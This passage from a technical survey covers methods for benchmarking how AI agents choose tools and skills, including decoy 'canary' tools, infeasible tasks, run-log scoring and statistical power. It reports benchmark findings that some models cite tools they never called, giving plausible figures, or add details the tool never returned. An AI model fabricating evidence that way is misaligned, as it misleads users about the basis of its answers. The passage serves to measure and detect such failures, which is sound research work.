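| Parameter trap | It requires an input the agent doesn't have | `get_weather_v2`, which needs an access key |
| Capability mirage | Its description exaggerates its power | `advanced_convert_units`, for 5 miles in kilometres |
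| Prerequisite blindness | It needs a login that the description omits | `private_read_file`, for a local notes file |
| Temporal decoy | It is an outdated version | `news_search_2023`, for the latest summit news |
| Granularity trap | It handles only one fixed case | `get_forecast_mumbai`, in place of the general forecast tool |

Eight models attempted 120 tasks under three conditions: without canaries, with the kinds of canary chosen for each task, and with all six kinds. Each model ran every condition three times, with the tools in a different order each time because order can affect the choice. This made 8,640 runs.

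With the chosen canaries present, the average share of tool calls that went to them ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 reached 31.1%, so larger models were not always safer. The six larger models called the capability mirage in 21.6% of the tasks that included it, prerequisite blindness in 9.4%, and the other four kinds in less than 3%. The small models fell for nearly all six kinds.

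Adding more canaries did not reliably make the test harder. When all six kinds were present, GPT-5.2's share of calls to canaries fell from 17.8% to 11.8%. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that capable models read the descriptions more carefully when the list contains more odd tools. This is another reason to choose distractors by kind as well as number.

Across the 2,880 runs with chosen canaries, runs that made a larger share of their calls to canaries tended to succeed less often, but the correlation was modest (−0.34). This figure pools all eight models, and a weak model may both choose bad tools and fail for other reasons, so it does not measure how much canaries reduce task success.

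Comparing each model's success rate with and without the canaries is better evidence. The chosen canaries lowered GPT-5.2's success rate by 11 points and Llama's by 10, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant loss. With all six kinds of canary, the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B fell by 48 points.

Agents often recovered from a wrong first call. Those that later called a correct tool succeeded in 52% of runs, compared with 16% for those that did not. A benchmark that counts only the first choice would score both groups the same.

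### When the right choice is no skill

Zhu and colleagues' selection score allows for tasks with no right skill. An agent gets full credit on those tasks only if it opens nothing, which helps catch agents that open something every time. Leaving skills alone when none applies is a separate ability, since Han and colleagues found that the models best at using an applicable skill were not necessarily the best at this.

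Even a relevant skill may be unnecessary. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared paired runs with and without access to skills on several benchmarks. Access improved the outcome in about 14% of pairs, made it worse in about 8% and had no clear effect in the rest. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) lists use in the wrong context as one of the ways skills fail.

Chen and colleagues then trained models to decide when to open a skill. At selected points in a run, they created two continuations from the same history, one in which the agent had to use the skill and one in which it had to skip it. They preferred the continuation that succeeded, or the shorter one if both succeeded. If both failed, they discarded the pair.

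On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, access to skills lowered the success rate of a Qwen3-8B agent that had already been trained to do the tasks without them by 3.1 points. After further training in when to open skills, the agent's success rate was 7.8 points above its original rate without skills, and its average use of skills fell from 2.55 per task to 0.44. On a function-calling benchmark, however, a trained agent used skills more often than before and succeeded more often. The number of skills an agent opens is therefore a poor measure of how well it chooses.

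Benchmark authors could use the same forked runs to decide whether a task belongs in the no-skill group. If the continuation that skips the skill does as well as the one that uses it, there is little reason to penalise an agent for skipping it. The two continuations share a history up to the point of decision, so comparing them is fairer than comparing separate runs that happened to use or skip the skill.

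### When the needed tool is missing

Sometimes the right choice is to stop because the agent lacks a tool the task requires. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) constructs such tasks in three steps.

1. Three strong models attempt tasks that come with a fixed set of tools.
2. For each task that all three solve, the researchers find the tools that every successful run used.
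3. They remove those tools.

This produced 1,036 tasks from four existing benchmarks. The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible and to give a stop signal if it was not. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the share of infeasible tasks on which a model wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued 99.1% of the time.

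Having one model plan before another acted lowered the rate, to 2.6% for the best pair. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that agents choose skills better before they start work. But an agent that always stops would score a perfect 0%, so a benchmark also needs feasible versions of the same tasks.

The researchers also report that models correctly completed many of the infeasible tasks, possibly from memory. Their published counts don't show how many. For all nine models, the number of tasks "correctly completed" equals the number on which the model continued, which would mean that no continued attempt failed.

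Unlike removing a tool, removing a skill often leaves the agent able to produce something. Without the calendar skill, it can add up sales by quarter but can't know when the firm's fiscal year begins. A good agent would ask, or state its assumption in the report. The author must decide in advance whether the verifier accepts either response, because a verifier that only compares totals would fail both a careful agent and one that silently assumed January.

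### When a distractor turns out to work

Benchmark authors usually rely on their own judgement to label a tool a "distractor", and sometimes an agent's choice of that tool is reasonable. In one canary run, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked for a five-day forecast for Mumbai and called `get_forecast_mumbai`. The benchmark counts this as a mistake because the tool is too specific. But if the tool returns all five days, the user has no reason to complain. An agent that picks the "research-grade" unit converter has likewise chosen badly only if that tool is slower, more expensive or less accurate than the ordinary one.

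Other studies have borderline cases too. Liu and colleagues' random distractors included `pdf-reader` when the right skill was `pdf`, and `excel` when it was `xlsx`. Agents opened such near-duplicates in less than 1% of cases, too few to affect the main result. Two people checked 283 of the infeasible tasks and found that about 5% still had a usable substitute for the missing tool.

Song and Wei's leading example is more doubtful. In all 26 runs they describe of the coin-counting task, agents opened a skill named `video-frame-extraction` because its description seemed to fit better than those of the right skills. But *Beyond Gain* excluded this task because it requires a particular way of sampling the video, so an agent could follow the distractor, count the coins correctly and still fail. The number of such confusions is also uncertain, because the five most frequent add up to 109 runs,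 but only about 44 of the 494 runs with the full library opened any distractor.

Grading by outcome avoids some of these errors. The canary study's judge is a language model from outside the tested group, and it accepts results that the agent reached with a different tool or by reasoning. A harmless choice therefore doesn't lower the success rate, but the count of calls to canaries still penalises it.

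A distractor should count as an acceptable choice in a selection score if agents pass about as often with it alone as with the right skill. Song and Wei similarly define a right skill by its measured gain over no skill, but they applied this test only to the skills written for each task. Testing all 202 skills on every task would take a very large number of runs. Running the library condition first and then testing only the distractors that agents opened would take fewer.

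## Checking from the run record which skill was used

A failed run counts the same in the pass rate whether the agent opened the wrong skill or opened the right one and then made a mistake. The run record shows which skill the agent opened, so benchmark designers can use it to score the choice separately from the result.

### Precision and recall of skill use

Precision is the share of the skills an agent used that were right for the task, and recall is the share of the right skills that the agent used.

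precision = right skills used / all skills used

recall = right skills used / all right skills

Suppose a quarterly sales report needs two skills, the firm's calendar and its refund rules, and the library holds 20.

| Skills the agent opened | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar and refunds | 100% | 100% |
| Calendar only | 100% | 50% |
| Calendar, payroll and tax filings | 33% | 50% |
| All 20 | 10% | 100% |
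| None | undefined | 0% |

An agent can get perfect recall by opening every skill, or perfect precision by opening a single obvious one. Zhu and colleagues therefore score selection with F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is 40% for the agent that opened three skills and 18% for the agent that opened all 20.

In the last row of the table, the agent opens no skills, so precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Demystifying Agent Skills* counts it as zero, while Liu and colleagues leave such runs out. If an agent opens only the right skill in three runs out of ten and nothing in the other seven, its precision is 30% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Because Liu and colleagues leave out the empty runs, their three models could have precision between 76% and 89% in a library with 1,000 irrelevant skills while opening only 27.4% of the right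 ones.

### Naming a skill, opening it and acting on it

Both measures depend on what the author counts as use. An agent can name a skill in its plan, open the skill's file, or do what the skill prescribes, each without doing the others.

An agent's mention of a skill is the weakest evidence that it used the skill. Liu and colleagues describe a run on a cruise-control task in which GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills, opened only one of them and failed the task. In *ToolFailBench*, a benchmark of how models use tools, Soni (2026) found that the small model glm-4-9b made no valid tool calls on the tasks that required one, but some of its answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible figures. A program that searches the log for names will count the skills or tools named in such runs as used. Han and colleagues had this problem in early versions of SKILL-USE, when their text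 searches matched file names in the model's own commentary. They now search only the structured fields that record tool calls.

It is easier to verify that an agent opened a skill, but harnesses log this differently. Claude Code has a dedicated command for loading a skill, whereas an agent in Codex opens the skill's file directly. Liu and colleagues count both loading commands and direct reads. A benchmark author also has to decide how to treat a command that prints every file in the skills folder, since the agent then sees the right skill without having chosen it.

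Acting on a skill leaves evidence only if the skill changes something observable. In the sales task with steadily rising figures, the choice of skill changes the first-quarter total, which is 330 if the agent started the year in February and 390 if it started in April. An agent that opened both the firm's calendar and the tax skill, then reported 330, used the right one. An agent could also report 330 by guessing February without opening either skill, so the total is best read together with the log.

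Opening is the most practical measure of selection, provided that the author scores acting separately.

### Opening and following in SKILL-USE

Han and colleagues do this with 79 skills and 177 tasks. They ran eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and scored each run on three measures:

- **Trigger** is 1 if the agent opened the relevant skill and 0 if it didn't.
- **Compliance** is the weighted share of the skill's prescribed steps that the agent carried out.
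- **Boundary** is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that it respected.

The combined score is

Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary)

An agent that opens the skill, carries out 60% of the steps and respects 80% of the prohibitions scores 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66. The same work scores zero if the agent doesn't open the skill.

The best combined score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. The table gives six of the eight models in that harness.

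| Model | Runs in which it opened the skill | Compliance once open | Boundary once open | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 0.625 | 0.723 | 0.613 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.597 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 0.592 | 0.698 | 0.501 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 0.588 | 0.699 | 0.250 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7% | 0.576 | 0.464 | 0.190 |

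GLM-5.1 opened the skill in only a third of its runs, but once it had done so it carried out the steps as well as Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed skills about as well as MiniMax-M3, which has twice its combined score. Someone who saw only the last column might try to make these models better at following instructions, when their main difficulty is noticing that a skill applies. (The paper's appendix gives lower combined scores for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.202 and 0.195. Those fit the other columns better, and the ranking is the same.)

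The Codex results are some evidence that these models follow skills well on more than just easy tasks. In Codex, GLM-5.1 opened the skill in 70.6% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.0%, about twice as often as before, but their Compliance fell only to 0.599 and 0.571. The harness changed too, so this isn't a clean test. In a separate Codex experiment, Han and colleagues put the full text of the skill into the agent's initial instructions. This mostly increased how often agents engaged with the skill and hardly changed how well they followed it.

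Other models open the skill but score low on Compliance. Qwen3.6-Max opened it in 68.4% of its Codex runs but had a Compliance of only 0.304. Han and colleagues call a run a "sham trigger" if the agent opens the skill but scores below 0.3 on Compliance.

Compliance alone would be poor evidence that an agent had read the skill. Kimi-K2.6's average Compliance in Claude Code is 0.447 over all runs and 0.576 over the runs in which it opened the skill, which implies about 0.38 for the runs in which it didn't. In those runs it still met more than a third of the requirements by weight, although the masked-skill check was supposed to leave only requirements that an agent would miss without the skill. Multiplying by Trigger removes that credit from the combined score, but the requirements are still worse than intended at distinguishing agents that read the skill from those that didn't.

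The run record shows whether an agent opened a skill, but deciding whether the agent followed it often takes judgement. Han and colleagues check each requirement with a program where they can and otherwise ask GPT-5.4 a yes-or-no question about it. When they rescored 83 runs three times, the combined score for a single run had a standard deviation of about 0.14. One run's score is therefore only a rough guide, though averages over many tasks are steadier.

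Han and colleagues also compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill with runs of the same model and task without a library. Agents with a combined score below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they had without skills, and those with a higher score completed more. Han and colleagues think half-following a skill does harm because the agent commits to the prescribed tools or format but doesn't finish the procedure. They may be right, but runs that go wrong for other reasons will also tend to have both low Compliance and an unfinished task.

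### Does success depend on opening the right skill?

*Demystifying Agent Skills* reports a result that seems to show that choosing the right skill is unimportant. The researchers gave agents SkillsBench tasks with libraries of 5 to 100 skills. Each library included the right skill, and the rest were random, similar or dissimilar distractors. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI harness and GPT-5.4 in Codex, with five attempts per task. A program searched the run records for every skill the agent had "inspected or invoked".

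| | 5 skills | 100 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 29.6% | 3.3% |
| Recall | 63% | 64% |
| Success | 36.4% | 39.3% |

The recall row averages the paper's figures for each agent and type of distractor. The researchers conclude from the precision and success figures that exact invocation of the right skill is "neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for success".

The fall in precision is partly arithmetic. If one skill is right, an agent that opens everything has a precision of 20% in a library of five and 1% in a library of 100, although its behaviour hasn't changed. With 100 skills, Gemini's recall was 62% to 67% and its precision 0.7%, almost exactly what an agent would get by opening all 100 in two-thirds of its runs and none in the rest. Gemini might have browsed the skills one at a time, or the program might have counted a command that displayed the whole folder as opening every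 skill. Neither would mean that Gemini had mistaken a distractor for the right skill. The two agents' average precision was 63.7% when asked to pick the useful skills from 100 without doing the task.

Agents had the right skill open about as often in the large library as in the small one (recall barely changed), so it is unsurprising that they succeeded about as often.

The results support the claim that invoking the right skill isn't enough to pass a task. Assuming each task has one right skill, agents with 100 skills opened the right one in about 64% of runs and passed 39%, so in at least 25% of runs they opened the right skill and still failed. This is unsurprising, since reading a procedure doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

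Whether invocation is necessary for passing depends on what "exact" means. If it means opening the right skill and nothing else, agents can have done that in at most 3.3% of runs, because average precision was 3.3%. At least 36% of runs therefore passed some other way, though many of those agents may have read the right skill along with others. If "exact" only means that the right skill was among those opened, agents missed it in about 36% of runs, and the published averages are compatible with all of those runs failing. With random distractors, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 41.6% to 73.6% between 5 and 100 skills, and its success rate rose from 24.3% to 44.8%, which hints at a link between opening the right skill and passing.

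Running agents without any skills directly tests whether the skills are necessary, and on SkillsBench agents pass about a third of these runs. The conclusion is therefore right about many SkillsBench tasks, but because those tasks depend only weakly on their skills. If missing a skill lowers the pass rate by the 13.4 points that Zhu and colleagues measured, a 20-point fall in recall lowers the overall pass rate by less than 3 points. On a task where only the skill states when the firm's year begins, the same fall in recall would have an obvious effect on the pass rate.

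In Liu and colleagues' experiment, agents opened too few skills instead of too many. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills lowered the average share of tasks solved within three attempts from 51.6% to 38.6%. On a subset of 37 tasks, the share Claude Opus 4.6 solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, even though its recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. This result is better evidence that a strong agent can often manage without the skill.

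### Skipped calls, ignored results and invented evidence

With tools, the run record also contains what the tool returned, so an author can check whether the agent used that output. Soni built ToolFailBench to do this. Of its 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, 750 require a tool. The mock tools return values, such as a company's share price, that differ from the ones a model is likely to remember. If the answer contains the tool's value, the model almost certainly took it from the tool.

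Soni sorts the failures on these questions into three kinds. In a skipped call, the model never makes a valid call. In an ignored result, it calls the tool but doesn't use the returned value. In invented evidence, it uses the tool but adds structured details, such as a filing date, that the tool didn't return. The other 250 questions need no tool, and a model fails one if it calls a tool. A program and two language models label each run by majority vote.

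The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, used tools cleanly on 86.3% of the questions that required them. The table compares three others.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean use | 79.3% | 79.3% | 62.6% |
| Skipped call | 19.9% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| Ignored result | 0.7% | 4.4% | 11.2% |
| Invented evidence | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Unneeded call, on the 250 other questions | 0% | 0% | 77.7% |

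Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same score, but Claude ignored tool results more than six times as often. Training Qwen3.6-27B to stop ignoring tool results would improve its score very little, because nearly all its failures were skipped calls. Without questions that need no tools, the benchmark would not show that Llama-3.1-70B calls tools unnecessarily. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, made no unneeded calls, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference.

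ToolFailBench is less informative about which tool a model chooses, because each subject has nine tools but there is no label for calling the wrong one. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) separate errors in choosing a tool from errors in its arguments and in handling its output. They altered the tool descriptions, the requests, the tool outputs and the running conditions in turn, and altering the outputs reduced performance the most. Much of the loss therefore came after the model had chosen a tool, and a pass rate would not have distinguished it from errors in choosing the tool.

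### Matching the calls or checking the result

Researchers disagree about whether to grade tool use by comparing the agent's calls with a reference or by checking the final state of the environment. *UniToolCall* (2026) compares each call's tool name and arguments with the correct ones. This takes few resources and identifies the step at which the agent went wrong.

Comparing a run with a reference can also penalise good work. An agent could total the firm's sales with a database query or a spreadsheet tool, but if the reference contained only the query, using the spreadsheet would count as a mistake. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) say that writing out every valid sequence of steps is prohibitively expensive. They instead have a language model judge each step against the evidence the agent has gathered so far, without a reference.

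*AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, also compares an agent's calls with a reference, but less strictly. An author can list several valid routes, allow extra arguments or compare tool names only. The program matches as many of the agent's calls to reference calls as possible, then computes precision and recall. The score is optimistic because the program uses the route that best fits the agent's calls. The toolkit's documentation also warns that agreement with a reference isn't evidence of success, since a list of calls doesn't show that the agent used their results.

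In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of mapping and geographic analysis, agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated across models (0.99), so either would have ranked the models in much the same order. But the operations score greatly overstates how much of the work was usable, and the benchmark treats the output as its main measure.

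A final-state check accepts any sequence of actions that produces the correct final state. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), the evaluator replays the correct actions on a database and compares the result with the agent's final database. Where no real database exists, *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses one language model to infer the state from the agent's calls and another to judge whether it meets the goal, which adds two possible sources of grading error.

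A final-state check can't show where a run failed or detect a poor choice that happened to work. It is also useless on its own for tasks that only read data. An agent that prepares the sales report changes nothing in the firm's database, so the final state is the same whichever calendar the agent used, and the verifier has to check the report.

*ParaAgent* (2026) combines the approaches in a training reward. The agent earns credit for finding the reference tools, for calling them successfully and for giving an answer that the tool results support. It can't earn full credit for correct calls with a wrong answer or for a plausible answer without tool evidence. Training needs a single number, but in a benchmark a merged score brings back the original difficulty, because a reader can't tell where an agent lost credit.

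Matching tool calls against a reference is the right basic method for measuring selection, since a final-state check doesn't measure choice. The benchmark's author should accept equivalent tools, since even a call to a canary tool may serve the user well, and should report precision alongside recall. The author should judge task success by the finished work.

### Choice against success

With both scores, an author can put every run into one of four groups.

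| Choice | Result | What it suggests about the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Passed | The task is feasible with the skill, though the agent might have passed without it |
| Right | Failed | The work is hard after the choice, the skill is poor, or the verifier rejects good work |
| Wrong or none | Passed | The task doesn't need the skill, a distractor also works, or the verifier is too lenient |
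| Wrong or none | Failed | The wrong choice may have caused the failure, or the agent would have failed anyway |

No group is informative alone. Suppose two benchmarks each record 100 runs of the same agent.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice, passed | 45 | 30 |
| Right choice, failed | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong choice, passed | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong choice, failed | 35 | 20 |

Suppose that on two benchmarks, A and B, an agent chooses the right skill in 60% of runs and passes 50% of all runs. On A, it passes 75% of runs after a right choice and 12.5% after a wrong one, a difference of 62.5 percentage points. On B, it passes 50% of runs after either choice. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the two averages, as *Demystifying Agent Skills* does.

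Authors should fill in the table for each task before combining the results, because agents may choose well mainly on the easy tasks. They also need a category for runs in which the agent opened the right skill and several others. Most of Gemini's runs with 100 skills would belong there, and labeling them "right" or "wrong" would decide the result in advance. Where the output shows which skill the agent acted on, as the rising sales figures do, authors can use it to sort these runs.

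The runs that passed after a wrong choice are the most useful to read, because they can expose a fault in the benchmark. The agent may have found the February calendar in the payroll skill or in last year's report, or used ordinary quarters on data where the totals happened to agree. Each case needs a different repair, and the run record helps the author tell which one occurred. If the verifier accepted a wrong report, the fault is in the verifier. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) looks for verifier faults in tool-calling benchmarks by comparing each automatic verdict with an expert's reading of the run record.

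Failures after a right choice deserve the same treatment, since they would include the case of an agent that counted the coins in the game video correctly but failed because it sampled the wrong frames. If most of these failures are ordinary slips, such as a mistyped file path, the author can make the task easier to carry out without making the choice easier. That raises the pass rate only after a right choice, which widens the gap between the pass rates for right and wrong choices.

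## Deciding whether a measured difference is real and holds for other models

An author also needs more runs to tell agents apart when the gap between the pass rates after right and wrong choices is smaller. In the earlier example, agent A chose the right skill 90% of the time and agent B 50%. They scored 79.5% and 77.5% when a wrong choice lowered the pass rate by 5 points, and 74% and 50% when it lowered the rate by 60.

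### How many runs it takes

Two equally good agents rarely get exactly equal scores, because each attempt involves some luck. A statistical test limits how often luck passes for a real difference, usually to 5% of the comparisons in which no difference exists. The test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and 80% is a common target. If the agents' true pass rates are p and q, each agent needs about this many independent runs:

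n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 7.85 is the square of 2.80, which comes from the 5% limit and the 80% target.

| What the author compares | Agent A | Agent B | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, where a wrong choice costs 5 points | 79.5% | 77.5% | about 6,600 |
| Pass rate, where a wrong choice costs 60 points | 74% | 50% | about 60 |
| Share of runs in which the agent opened the right skill | 90% | 50% | about 17 |

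The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the first comparison needs about 110 times as many runs as the second. The third needs the fewest because the run record shows the choice directly, although it can't show how much a wrong choice harms the result.

These figures assume that each run uses a different task. SkillsBench, with 87 tasks, is large enough for the second comparison but far too small for the first.

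*Skill-Venus* reports a real case of the same problem, in which one agent, Qwen3.8-27B, was given several search methods for finding skills. On 72 SkillsBench tasks, the best method found 31% of the right skills and the worst found 17%, but the agent's pass rate was 48.1% with the best and 47.7% with the worst. On SkillBench-Venus-E, the same two methods found 68% and 50% of the right skills, and the agent's average scores were 71.5 and 61.4 out of 100. A researcher who saw only the SkillsBench pass rates would have had no reason to prefer the better method.

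### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Much of the noise in a comparison arises because some tasks are far harder than others. If each agent attempts its own random sample of tasks, one may get easier tasks. Pairing removes this source of luck by giving both agents the same tasks and averaging the differences between their results on each task.

In *OpenGameEval*, which used 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, pairing reduced the smallest difference that the researchers could detect with 80% power from 18.3 points to 9.2 for a typical pair of models. Achieving the same reduction without pairing would take about four times as many tasks.

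*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives the formula for a paired comparison:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of shared tasks and s is the standard deviation of the per-task differences between the two agents' scores. If s is 40 points, 87 tasks can be enough to detect a difference of about 12 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take more than 3,000 tasks.

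When each agent has attempted each task once, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which the agents' results differ. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, both agents pass 60, both fail 20, only agent A passes 14, and only agent B passes 6. A is 8 points ahead, but if the agents were equally good, the 20 tasks on which their results differ would split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time. This lead is therefore only weak evidence that A is better.

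Comparing more models produces more differences by chance. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about four pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *Science Prediction Universe* applies the Holm correction, which limits these false positives by requiring stronger evidence. At its strictest level, 2.80 in the formula becomes 4.26, so detecting the same difference takes about 2.3 times as many tasks.

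### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Running the July sales task a hundred times would give a precise pass rate for that task, but it wouldn't show how the agent does on invoices. Repeated runs of the same task tend to be correlated, and the design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an average. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, repeated each task 13 times and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. Thirteen runs of a task therefore gave only as much information as between one and about five independent runs. The researchers had planned the study as if every run were independent, and had to redo the analysis with the task as the unit.

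The design effect is large when an agent passes a task either every time or never. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, ran an agent three times on the test tasks of three benchmarks. The agent had mixed results, with at least one pass and one failure, on few of them:

| Benchmark | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, work in a command-line terminal | 1 of 18 |
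| τ³-bench, customer service | 16 of 75 |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 22 of 120 |

On all the other tasks, the second and third runs only repeated the first result.

Other agents are less consistent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Their figures imply that if each task were attempted five times, one agent would get both successes and failures on 37% of tasks and a stronger one on 27%. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from one pass through the 500 tasks to another. The variation remained even when the models were set to always choose the most likely next token.

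Repeated passes can therefore show which of two agents is better on these 500 tasks, but not which is better on software faults in general. If the score for one pass has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, detecting a 2-point difference between the agents takes about nine passes each.

With too few repeats, luck can easily reverse a ranking. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared pairings of coding agents and models on a single task. With three runs per pairing, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. The researchers advise choosing the number of runs based on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

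An author with a fixed number of runs will usually learn more from adding tasks than from repeating them. *Beyond Gain* estimates how often judgments about whether a model can do without a skill would be wrong. The error rate would be about 16.1% with one task run three times, 15.2% with that task run nine times, and 11.4% with three different tasks run once each. By this estimate, one run per task is best unless writing a task costs more than about three runs. Expert-written tasks often cost far more than that, so their authors have good reason to run each one several times.

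### A bootstrap over tasks

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the benchmark. It treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks the author might have written. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax, used one on 40 cases with five runs each. For two agents, the procedure works like this:

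1. Average each agent's repeated runs on each task.
2. Subtract one agent's average from the other's, which leaves one difference per task.
3. Draw a new set of tasks at random from the old one, with the same number of tasks. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
4. Average the differences in the new set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval to report.

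If the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to the particular tasks the author wrote. Averaging the repeats of each task first ensures that the procedure doesn't count them as separate tasks.

The same method works for a skill gain, with the two conditions in place of the two agents. The three office tasks in the earlier example had gains of +100, 0 and −33 points, an average of 22. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three tasks from these three with replacement. One draws the first task three times and another draws the third task three times, so the 95% interval runs from −33 to +100. Three tasks are far too few to show whether the skills help.

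The author should draw similar tasks together, as whole families. For example, a benchmark with 20 tasks in five versions each has closer to 20 independent tasks than 100. In *OpenGameEval*, several tasks share a game world, but results within a world were no more alike than results from different worlds, so the researchers could draw tasks individually.

### Tasks that pass a filter by luck

None of these methods corrects for task selection. Authors often keep the tasks with the largest observed skill gains, and some of those gains are due to chance.

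Imagine 200 candidate tasks that an agent passes half the time, with or without the skill. The author runs each task three times per condition and keeps those whose pass rate rises by at least two-thirds. The agent can meet that condition in three ways:

| Passes without the skill | Passes with the skill | Observed gain | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100 points | 1 in 64 |
| 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67 points | 3 in 64 |
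| 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 67 points | 3 in 64 |

The total probability is 7 in 64, so about 22 of the 200 tasks are selected. Their average observed gain is 71 points, although their true gain is zero. A bootstrap over the 22 tasks would give an interval far above zero, because it resamples the selected results without correcting for the selection.

The example overstates how many useless tasks get through, because few real tasks have pass rates near 50%. If pass rates were spread as Zhou and colleagues estimate for AutomationBench, only about 4 of the 200 would get through, but those 4 would still show an average gain of about 70 points.

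Choosing the best model on a leaderboard has the same effect, known as the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the 79.2% scored by each of the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, including 7 times by less than 0.9 points. To check their correction for luck, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half.

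Zhou and colleagues found a similar bias in skill optimizers, programs that rewrite a skill and keep the edits that raise an agent's score on a small set of tasks. They replayed the optimizers' selection rules with "edits" that changed nothing. With one model, the chance that an unchanged skill would reach a reported gain ranged from 25% to 94% across nine gains. On separate test tasks, 16 optimized skills across two models averaged only 0.1 points above the original.

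The remedy is to measure the difference again with results that played no part in the selection. If an author selected a model or a skill, the new results need to come from different tasks. If the author selected tasks, they need to come from fresh runs of those same tasks. Splitting the selected tasks in half doesn't help, because every one of them passed the filter. On fresh runs, the 22 lucky tasks would show an average gain close to zero.

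Requiring a large gain to appear twice also makes the filter stricter. Only about 2 of the 200 useless tasks would pass both times. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, optimizers that accepted any higher score kept 24% to 41% of unchanged skills. Requiring the score to be higher a second time reduced this to between 6% and 17%, but also led them to reject some real improvements. An author who filters twice still needs a third set of runs to measure the gain, because the second set was used for selection.

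Fresh runs don't correct for the peculiarities of the models used in the filter. Suppose one of those models always mishandles a certain file format unless it has the skill. The gain from the skill is real and will appear in every new run, but other models may handle the format correctly without the skill. The author should therefore also measure the gain with models that weren't used to choose the tasks.

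SkillBench-Venus-E largely shows that its measured gains are real and hold for other models. It apparently filtered tasks with three models and then tested 11, including two from the filter, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Those two gained an average of 51.0 points, compared with 51.4 for the six newer models not used in the filter. If luck or the quirks of the filtering models had produced much of the gain, the two should have gained noticeably more than the six.

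*Skill-Venus* does not state outright that the test results for those two models exclude the filtering runs. Several of the other models, such as GLM-5.3, are close relatives of the filtering models. All 11 models come from five Chinese model families and ran in a single harness. The results are therefore good evidence that the gain carries over to similar models, but weaker evidence that it carries over to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

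### Which models gain from a skill

Even an accurately measured gain is specific to the model tested. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) gave six models the same skill for spreadsheet work. The skill added 1.8 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and 9.5 to Qwen3.5-35B's.

Yang and colleagues kept 103 of 607 pairs of task and skill. On these pairs, skills raised the scores of frontier models by an average of 29.2 points and those of weak models by 1.2. These two averages alone don't establish that weak models can't use skills.

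The selection rule partly creates that contrast. A pair normally qualified only if the frontier models gained at least 10 points and at least 10 points more than the weak models. The researchers also dropped pairs on which the weak models scored 80% or more with the skill, which removed some of the weak models' successes. Across all 607 tasks, the gains showed no clear pattern by model strength.

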